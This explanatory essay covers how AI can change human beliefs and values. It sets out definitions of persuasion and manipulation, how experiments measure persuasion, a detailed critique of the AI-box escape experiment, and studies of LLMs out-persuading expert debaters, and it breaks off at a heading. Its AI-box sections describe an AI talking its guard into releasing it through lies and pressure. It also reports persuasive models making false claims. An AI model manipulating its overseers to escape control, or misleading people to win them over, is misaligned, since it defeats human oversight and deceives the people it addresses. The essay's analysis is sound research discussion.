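# How advanced AI could change human beliefs and values: argument, spectacle and long contact, compared with the AI-box experiment

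## What persuasion and manipulation are, and how a change of mind is measured

Persuasion is influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs, values or behaviour. People persuade one another by arguing, choosing which truths to tell, lying, staging spectacles and spending years together. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do some of this too, and many researchers have recently studied how well. The AI-box experiment illustrates an older form of the same worry. In it, a confined AI can affect the world only by exchanging text with a person who has the power to release it. The experiment involves one listener, one medium and one decision, whereas an AI outside the box might talk with millions of people for months and change anything from their opinion about a tax to their idea of how to live. Psychologists have separate words for the things that might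 change.

### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A belief is about what is true, an attitude is a stance for or against something, and a value is about what matters. Suppose a town council wants to close the street outside a primary school to cars. Maria, a resident, thinks the closure would prevent accidents, which is a belief. She supports it, which is an attitude. She also holds that children's safety matters more than drivers' convenience, which is a value.

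*Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. Values are abstract ideals that guide a person across many situations, and they are more central to a person's sense of who they are. The two can change separately. If a neighbour shows Maria that the closure would only shift traffic to a more dangerous road, her belief changes and her attitude probably follows, but she still values safety, which is why she changes sides. If instead she came to care more about freedom of movement than about safety, she would turn against the closure without learning any new facts, and she might well turn against speed limits too.

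So a change in a value has wider effects than a change in an attitude, and it tends to change other values too. Schwartz (2022), whose model of human values is among the most influential, holds that people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation (roughly, tradition and security), and another between care for others and self-advancement. In experiments that Hanel and colleagues review, strengthening one kind of value also strengthened similar values and weakened opposing ones. In another experiment they report, an attack on the value of equality changed people's attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did, probably because people rarely hear their values questioned and so have few defences ready. Researchers still dispute whether anyone can shift values across a whole society or whether values are too deeply rooted.

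Most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes, though their titles may suggest otherwise. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compares people's ratings of moral judgements before and after a chat, which are closer to attitudes than to values. A changed value should also show up in situations the conversation didn't cover.

### Kinds of influence

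Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a scheme for classifying influence in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) and refined it for experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The scheme defines persuasion as influence that its target could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation.

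Say a campaigner wants Maria to sign a petition for the closure. Rational persuasion uses openly stated reasons and evidence that she can examine and reject. For example, the campaigner shows her the accident figures and says where they come from. Manipulation bypasses or weakens her ability to reason. The campaigner might tell her that every other parent has noticed her name is missing. Deception is a form of manipulation that works by deliberately causing a false belief. The campaigner might make up a story about a car hitting a child last winter.

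In this scheme, coercion and nudging are related to manipulation but distinct from it. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's choices, as when the campaigner threatens to get Maria sacked unless she signs. Nudging changes how the choice is presented, for example with a form on which "yes" is already ticked.

Not everyone follows this scheme. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect, and contrasts it with manipulation. Writers also disagree about whether persuasion must be intentional. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), define AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone meant it to. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google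 did not intend to convince him. Intent is rarely an issue in experiments, because the researchers give the model a side to argue.

Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into three families, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each definition excludes cases that another includes. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and peer pressure do not count, because the target almost always notices them, and they may not count if it has to involve a trick. But if every non-rational influence counts, so does wearing a clean shirt to a job interview. Some philosophers have concluded that no strict definition is possible and that influences are only more or less like the clear cases. DeepMind's working definition is good enough for testing,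 but any figure for how often an AI manipulates people depends on it.

The same scheme separates process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to decide for herself, from outcome harm, which is any bad result of the decision, such as illness or lost money. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation always causes process harm, even when it fails to change anything. Rational persuasion does not, but it can still end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI that gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. A good outcome does not remove the process harm either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has resolved to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would forgive the friend, but many would still say that it would have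 been better to help her honestly, if there had been a way.

The distinction also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which is a test of outcome.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the campaigner tells Maria, truthfully, that a car killed a child on her street ten years ago, and shows her a photograph of the bicycle. The photograph adds no information, but it frightens her. Graphic warnings about smoking work in much the same way, and few people would call those manipulation. One plausible test comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. The norm for an emotion is that it should suit the situation. If the street really is dangerous, Maria's fear suits it, and the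 photograph helps her take a real risk seriously. If the campaigner knows that the street has been among the safest in town ever since, and chose the photograph to keep her from asking about the other years, the same true statement is manipulation.

That test needs facts about the risk and the persuader's purpose, which a transcript may not contain. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to fear among their manipulative cues, so a person or program has to decide which warnings count as such appeals. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They add that even a sound argument comes closer to manipulation when it uses jargon the listener cannot follow.

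### How experiments measure a change

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support the street closure. They ask participants to rate their support for it from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to one of two conversations. One group talks with an AI instructed to argue for the closure. The control group talks with an AI about a neutral topic, such as cooking. Afterwards, everyone rates their support again.

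Say both groups start at an average of 49. The group that talked with the persuasive AI ends at 58 and the control group at 50. The effect is 58 minus 50, or 8 percentage points. Comparing the first group only with its own starting point would have given 9, but the control group's rise shows that one of those points would have come anyway, from answering the same question twice or from something in the news. Because the control group had a neutral chat, both groups spent time typing to a machine, so that experience cannot explain the gap. Random assignment means that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. If people had chosen their own conversation, those who already had doubts about cars might have chosen the persuasive AI.

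Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to compare AI systems with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The control was a chat about a non-political topic.

An 8-point shift is an average change, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in five may have moved by 40 while the rest didn't move at all, and those are very different results for an election or a petition. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

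Some studies report effects as odds ratios or standard deviations. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 50 people in 100 sign a petition after talking with an AI (odds of 50 to 50, or 1) and 40 in 100 sign in the control group (odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67), the odds ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1.0 would mean no effect. The number of signers in this example is only a quarter higher with the AI, but an odds ratio of 1.5 is easy to misread as "one and a half times as many people". A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on the 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 8-point shift is 0.32 standard deviations. This unit lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. For instance, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) equates 0.36 standard deviations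 with 0.49 points on a five-point scale. That sounds much smaller than an 8-point shift, but the scale is also much shorter.

Whatever the unit, the measured effect depends on what the control group did. In their manipulation experiments, Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot with a set of cards that argued for one side. Their odds ratios therefore show the chatbot's effect relative to the cards. More persuasive cards would make the same chatbot look weaker, while using a neutral chat as the control would make it look stronger.

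### What the ratings leave out

A rating taken minutes after a conversation cannot show whether the change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the policies again five to ten months later, and 2,782 did. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.4 to 3.3. The remaining effect is some evidence that participants weren't merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because they would have had little reason to keep that up for months.

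The rating also doesn't show whether anyone will act on it. Burtell and Woodside recall an old distinction in persuasion research between an opinion, the answer a person usually gives to a particular question, and an attitude, an inclination to approach or avoid something. By that definition, a number on a scale is an opinion. How well such answers predict behaviour varies a lot. According to Hanel and colleagues, they predict it better when the question matches the act in target, context and time, and attitudes predict voting better than they predict staying off drugs.

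Some experiments avoid this problem by measuring what people do. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, so each percentage point of effect was worth a penny per person. A donation is better evidence than a rating, though giving up part of a bonus just earned in a study is probably easier than giving to a stranger at the door.

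Finally, the scale does not show whether the claims that changed someone's mind were true or what methods the persuader used. Someone who ends at 58 because of real accident figures gets the same score as someone who ends there because of invented ones. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because honest reasons and manipulative cues may both have contributed to it, and the measure cannot separate them. Asking the participants does not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues checked persuaders' claims and found a correlation of 0.05 between the share that was inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were.

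## What the AI-box experiment assumes and what its results show

In the early 2000s, people who expected machines to become smarter than humans had a common proposal for keeping them safe. Programmers would build the AI on sealed hardware and talk to it through a single text channel until they were convinced it was harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the programmers were the weak point. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to a mailing list, presents the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker proposes the box, and the other replies that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human can probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The first speaker can't imagine any words with that power and points out that the guard can always say no. They agree to test the claim with a human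 playing the AI.

The dialogue contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a superhuman mind could take over a human one through text alone. The second, more modest claim is that a person who can't imagine being persuaded may still be persuadable. A game between two humans bears directly only on the second claim, and Yudkowsky described its purpose in much the same way. When a member of the list called the experiments ridiculous and asked what they would prove, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that when people said they couldn't imagine being convinced, the experiments would show them they were wrong. Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) explained the reasoning. If you can't think of an argument that would move you, your brain has searched for one and not found it yet, and someone else's search may do better.

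### The rules

In the AI-box experiment, two people talk in a private chat. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for at least two hours, and wins by not releasing the AI in that time. If the gatekeeper chooses to keep talking after that, the AI can still win.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) summarises the other rules. The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including using bad arguments, refusing to argue and dropping out of character. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage complained that Yudkowsky's rules also let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message and look at Facebook between messages. He banned both in his own version.

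The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything inside the story, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper must also release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Persuading the gatekeeper to run a harmless-looking program that secretly copied the AI to the internet would not count as a win. So the rules allow manipulation, and deception about everything except the release itself. The gatekeeper also decides whether the AI player broke the rules, because the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper sends an email saying so.

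Finally, neither player may reveal anything about the conversation except how it ended, unless both agree. When someone on the list asked to read the first two conversations, Yudkowsky replied on 9 July 2002 that he didn't want everyone reading them and deciding that they wouldn't have been convinced. That concern is reasonable, because the AI player might have tried a different approach on a reader who would have resisted that one. Another reason, given by Datawitch, is that players would say different things if they expected their words to be posted online. But the secrecy also means that nobody else can check why the gatekeeper gave in.

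### The known games

Yudkowsky played the AI five times. According to his page on the experiment, the first game was in March 2002, and Nathan Russell let him out. David McFadzean did the same by early July. Yudkowsky had offered to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if he failed. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he disliked how he behaved once he was losing.

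Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, according to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on a forum that Yudkowsky founded. Many of these opponents released him, but not all.

Tuxedage, a LessWrong member, played the AI four times in 2013 and won once, against SoundLogic. He gives his overall record as three wins and three losses, which seems to include games he played as gatekeeper. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* (2013) reports two of his losses as the AI. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and owed $750 if the AI got out. The first game, against Alexei, lasted two and a half hours, and the players had agreed that the gatekeeper would decide what was true in the story. The second lasted five hours.

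In 2024 Ra, playing the AI, persuaded the gatekeeper, Datawitch, to release it after about four hours. The two lived together but played from separate rooms. They didn't bet money on the game, because a sum large enough to matter to Datawitch would have been too much for Ra.

Excluding Corwin's games, for which LessWrong gives no exact score, these accounts cover ten games, and the AI was released in five. This doesn't establish a 50% success rate, because gatekeeper wins may be underreported. At least two people who commented on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeepers, one of them easily, and a commenter suspected that players seldom report a win they had expected. In a made-up example, people play 100 games and the AI gets out in five. All five of those results appear online, but only one in ten of the other 95 does. A reader would then find about 15 reports, a third of them AI wins, although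 the true rate was 5%. Tuxedage himself thought that gatekeepers should win by default and that AI wins were rare exceptions.

### How much the results prove

Even if no reports were missing, the sample would be very small. If Yudkowsky's five games had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He won both games with small stakes and only one of the three with large stakes. Larger stakes may make gatekeepers more likely to hold firm, but if stakes made no difference, there would still be a 30% chance that both small-stakes games were among his three wins.

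The players were not a random sample either. In 2002 Yudkowsky played people who said that not even a superhuman AI could persuade them, so they suited his purpose. By his account, the later players who offered him thousands of dollars seemed only curious. Tuxedage chose his last two opponents by taking the highest bids, and both already thought a superhuman AI might beat them. Before his game, Alexei put the chance of losing to one at 99% and the chance of losing to Tuxedage at 2%. The other gatekeeper's figures were 50% and less than 1%. Tuxedage admitted he wasn't sure that playing such people had changed anything.

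Alexei won, but afterwards he thought that being unable to imagine a convincing argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. This is the modest claim from 2002. Although Tuxedage had just lost to both gatekeepers, Alexei now thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% of the time, and the second gatekeeper said 90%. Tuxedage wondered whether people who had paid $300 were exaggerating the experience to justify the expense.

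It is also hard to know how firmly the losing gatekeepers meant to resist. Hal Finney, in a message also headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Finney, 2002), admired the first results but asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that other people question each gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest reasons for holding firm, so that readers could judge how committed the gatekeeper had been without seeing any of the game.

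Without seeing the conversation, readers can't rule out less flattering explanations for a win. A gatekeeper who worries about AI might let the AI out, or just agree to say so, to make other people worry too. Another might do it out of boredom or politeness. Yudkowsky has said that he didn't bribe anyone or otherwise break the spirit of the game, and that he used no clever trick. Nobody has shown otherwise, but readers have to take his word for it. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested a compromise in which a trusted third party would read the conversation and publish only a few facts, such as whether there was a real bribe and whether the gatekeeper had wanted to draw attention to AI safety. Something similar happened after Tuxedage's one win as the AI, when a commenter reported reading the log and finding that both players had kept to the rules. That makes outright fraud less likely,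 but it doesn't explain why the gatekeeper, SoundLogic, gave in.

SoundLogic also changed his mind later. When asked whether he stood by the release, he said that after a fair bit of thought he did not, although the feeling behind it had lasted for quite a while. Such regret would come too late for someone guarding a real AI, but it means that a release isn't evidence of a lasting change in what the gatekeeper believes or values. Each game records one act on one day, with no control group and no follow-up.

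The gatekeeper also knows it is a game. Typing the words releases nothing, so a player has much less to lose by giving in than a guard who expected a disaster. But a real AI could make real offers. A guard who believed the AI could cure a dying child would have a motive for releasing it that no player has. It isn't obvious which difference matters more, and we can't tell from the games.

### Prisoners, and the argument from a weaker mind

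Critics compare the experiment with prisons, which provide far more data. Prisoners talk to guards every day, many of them badly want to get out, and they have years rather than hours to work on the same people. Yet a commenter on Datawitch's post argued that they almost never talk their way out. Another commenter, who works in a hospital system, remembered two alerts about prisoners who had escaped while receiving treatment. But those prisoners had slipped away from their escorts, which takes a different skill from persuading a guard to let them out.

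The comparison with prisons is a good reason to doubt that ordinary people can talk their way past any guard who means to say no. It is less reassuring about whether an AI would stay in its box, because a prison doesn't depend on one guard refusing. A guard who wants to free a prisoner usually has to get past locked doors and colleagues, and risks going to prison too. In the AI-box experiment, one person can release the AI by typing a short sentence, without asking anyone. The prison record therefore supports splitting the power to release an AI among several people, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any one of them could resist a very persuasive speaker.

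Datawitch replies that the experiment also handicaps the person playing the AI. The gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, whereas a real guard would have to do it as a full-time job. The player can get out only with the gatekeeper's explicit consent, while a real AI might find a way to copy itself elsewhere. The player is also only human. Datawitch argues that if people sometimes win under those conditions, that is at least weak evidence that a much more intelligent AI could get out.

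Calling the argument "weak" seems right, because it works only if the human won by using something that a stronger mind would have more of. If Ra won by working out what would move Datawitch in particular, a more intelligent AI might do that faster and for more kinds of people. But if a gatekeeper gave in because the game had gone on all evening and nothing was at stake, greater intelligence has no bearing on the result, and the win is almost no evidence about a superhuman AI. Because the transcripts are hidden, nobody outside the game can tell which kind of win it was.

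Still, the games somewhat weaken the view they were meant to attack, held by the confident side in 2002, that a person firmly resolved to say no can simply keep saying it. One honest loss by such a person shows that this isn't true of everyone, and dismissing every reported loss would mean assuming a good deal of dishonesty or confusion. That is a reason not to rely on a guard's self-confidence. The games could not test the much stronger claim that a superhuman mind could take over almost anyone through a terminal.

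### What the setting leaves out

The AI-box setting has another problem as a model of how an AI could change people's minds, because it fixes five things that an AI in the world could vary. Playing more games and publishing the full transcripts would not solve this. The table uses the earlier example of Maria and the campaign to close the street outside a school to cars, this time with an AI as the campaigner.

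| What the setting fixes | The influence it rules out | What an AI could do outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| One listener | Social influence, in which people sway one another, and common knowledge of what others think | Persuade enough of Maria's neighbours that she sees posters for the closure in most windows and hears about it at the school gate |
| One medium, text | Voice, images, film and staged events | Send her a video of a near miss outside the school |
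| A short time | Trust, habit and dependence that build up over months | Help her children with their homework all winter before it mentions the street |
| A listener who knows the speaker is an AI | Influence that depends on posing as a human | Write to her as a worried parent from the next street |
| One decision at stake | Gradual changes in beliefs and values, with no clear moment at which to refuse | Never ask for her vote, but draw her attention to safety a little more each week until it outweighs her other concerns |

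Outside the experiment, these influences can work together. Maria could come to trust an AI after months of help with homework, hear her neighbours express the same view as the AI, and arrive at the council meeting already convinced, without ever having argued about the street.

The fourth restriction is the easiest to remove in an experiment. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, they did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person. They also didn't ask participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. A gatekeeper can treat everything the AI writes as an attempt to escape, but the participants had no such warning, and neither does someone who gets a message from a stranger online.

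The setting may also make words alone seem more persuasive than they are. The gatekeeper has promised two hours of attention, which few strangers on the internet get. Maria can close the window after two minutes, check a claim against another source, or ask her sister what she thinks. A real guard could sleep on a decision or consult colleagues, and the designers of the box could restrict the AI to short answers. Results from two hours of close conversation, in a game that people had asked or even paid to play, may not apply to someone half-reading a message on a bus.

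Yet the same setting may understate what an AI with more media, more time and more listeners could do. Holding out for an evening does not show whether a gatekeeper could resist an AI companion she had talked to for years, or a belief that all her friends had come to share. The gatekeeper has also agreed to resist the AI, while most people open a chatbot because they want help and may welcome its opinion.

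AI systems now routinely talk with more than a billion people and use the web. Datawitch notes that OpenAI and Google gave their systems internet access within months of launching them. The gatekeeper's job now exists mainly inside AI companies. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that staff there read a new model's output and help decide whether it is safe to release, and that many of them probably think they could not be talked into the wrong decision.

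## Argument in conversation: many facts, delivered fast

Like the AI-box experiment, most experiments on AI persuasion use text and a single listener. But their participants have no duty to refuse, and researchers can study tens of thousands of conversations instead of a handful of secret games.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a participant first picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to her, wrote a few lines about why, and explained how she thought Kamala Harris and Donald Trump differed on it. A program put her answers and her preference between the two candidates into the AI's instructions. The AI then had three rounds of conversation to move her towards a randomly chosen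 candidate.

One participant thought that the Democrats encouraged open borders. The AI called this a common worry, then denied that Harris supported open borders. It said she wanted better technology at the border, legal routes into the country, and action on the poverty and violence that make people leave home. It also connected the legal routes to the participant's view that immigrants should go through the proper process. The participant could then object, and the AI would answer in the same way.

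An AI can answer each person's own reasons, which a leaflet can't do, but the evidence that this is why it persuades is mixed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model added another 2.9. But a conversation lasting several minutes usually contains far more text than a 200-word message, so the extra effect need not come from fitting the replies to the person. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the AIs to give generic reasons and ignore the participant's concerns. These did almost as well as the ones that responded to them (8.4 points against 9.9, a difference that could easily be chance). Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports research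 in which neither customised messages nor conversations beat a single basic argument. So a good part of the effect may come from what the AI says, regardless of who it is talking to.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, they argued about British policies in text chats that typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers told the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

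The researchers tried hard to find strong human opponents. They held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid to research them. The best persuader in each group won £1,000.

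| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, after careers of typically 10,000 conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
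| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each layperson and debater. The best had an effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI was also more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

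The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts, so copying the AI's style badly does not explain why they were less persuasive than the AI. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back to train against the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many claims again. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and trailed by 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis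 that pools three experiments.)

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage over humans extends to soliciting donations. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Earlier work had found that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to take political action, so the researchers told the AI to concentrate on what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more of their £1 bonus, and people who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger donations, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

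### Holding the AI to human speed

In the 2026 experiments, elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote about 1,900 words, while the coached debaters wrote fewer than 300.

Throughput is how much text or how many claims a persuader delivers in a given time. To test how much it matters, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AIs down by holding back each reply for about 92 seconds and adjusting the instructions daily until the average message was about as long as a debater's. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

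Without its speed and length, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared expert. That is still impressive, but people who worry about AI persuasion usually imagine a machine that can choose exactly the words that will work. The slowed AI kept people talking for as many turns as the fast one, so longer attention doesn't explain the fast AI's advantage. People rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the fast one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how enjoyable it was and how well it seemed to understand them.

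The researchers think the number of factual claims explains most of this. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. It also predicted persuasion among the human groups, which suggests that knowing more facts can help people persuade too. Making more claims may be more persuasive because each one adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one point that matters to the listener, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

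The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The reported increase implies that the debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five after it. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else about the debaters made up the difference. The test changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more.

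UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan* (2025) describes a separate experiment with similar results. The AI wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. The humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person, while the AI was better at giving practical details, such as particular vegan brands. One of the researchers thought this was a main reason for the AI's success.

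Typing also puts people at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in a spoken debate. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, while an AI that spoke aloud would have to slow to a pace listeners could follow. The AI's lead might therefore be much smaller in speech, but these experiments didn't test that.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

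If the number of claims matters so much, anything that leads a model to make more of them should make it more persuasive. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, broadly support this. The researchers varied the models' instructions, training and size, and how much information the models were given about the participant.

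A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, while one told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6, or 27% more. Two methods that human campaigners value did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences without judging them.

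Training a system specifically to persuade also made it more persuasive, by as much as 51%. The successful method used a second model, which had learned from about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of open-source models by 2.3 points, from an average of 7.3. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect.

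Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by more, 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the later one differently. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025, so the trend may not hold for today's models. Still, the GPT-4o result suggests that a routine update could make an AI more persuasive, without anyone building a bigger model or trying to make it persuasive.

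Personalisation had the smallest reliable effect. Giving the model information about the participant, such as her first rating of the policy, her reasons, her age and the party she supported, added 0.4 points on average, and no version of it added more than 1. This is good evidence against the fear that a short profile of someone is enough to make an AI much more persuasive to her. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year, because no model in these experiments had nearly that much information about a participant.

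The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate instead of 16%.

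David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). In a further test, the researchers told one model to use invented information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which fits the view that the errors are a by-product of supplying so many facts.

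### Voters in three countries

Changing someone's mind about a presidential candidate should be harder than changing it about a policy they have seldom considered. Lin and colleagues tested whether talking with an AI could shift candidate preferences among 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. They compared people who had talked with an AI supporting one candidate with people who had talked with an AI supporting the other, with no neutral control group. On a 100-point scale of preference, the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

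Most of the movement came from people who initially opposed the candidate the AI argued for. Waldron reports that in the United States, the AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is small, but about four times the effect of campaign advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points.

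The American effect may be smaller because most voters had already heard so much about Trump. Lin and colleagues didn't test this directly, but it fits their smaller experiment on a 2024 Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a topic most people had probably thought about much less. Among 193 participants without a strong view, those whose AI argued for a yes vote ended 22.7 points more favourable than those whose AI argued for a no vote. Even strong opponents ended 14.8 points more favourable than a control group, who had talked with an AI about why cats are better than dogs.

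This experiment also gives a rare hint about whether an AI had changed values or only attitudes. If the participants had come to care more about personal freedom in general, they should also have become more favourable towards legalising other drugs. To some extent they did. The gap between the two groups was 8.9 points on legalising drugs in general, 5.3 on synthetic drugs and 2.6 on cannabis, though the cannabis gap could be chance. The effect was weaker on questions further from what the AI had talked about, so it looks more like a change of attitude with some spillover than a new value. However, many participants may already have made up their minds about cannabis, which would have left less room for change.

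In the Canadian and Polish election experiments, some of the AIs had instructions to stay general and avoid evidence and reasoned argument of any kind. One compared the economy to a ship in rough water, with the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, as its experienced captain. With these instructions, the gap between the two groups fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Because the instructions ruled out both facts and reasoning, the drop shows only their combined effect.

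Besides changing whom people preferred, the AI in the United States made its own candidate's supporters 2 to 3 points more likely to say they would vote. It also had instructions to discourage the other side from voting, for instance by arguing that a single vote makes no difference, but this had no detectable effect.

### The listener's side

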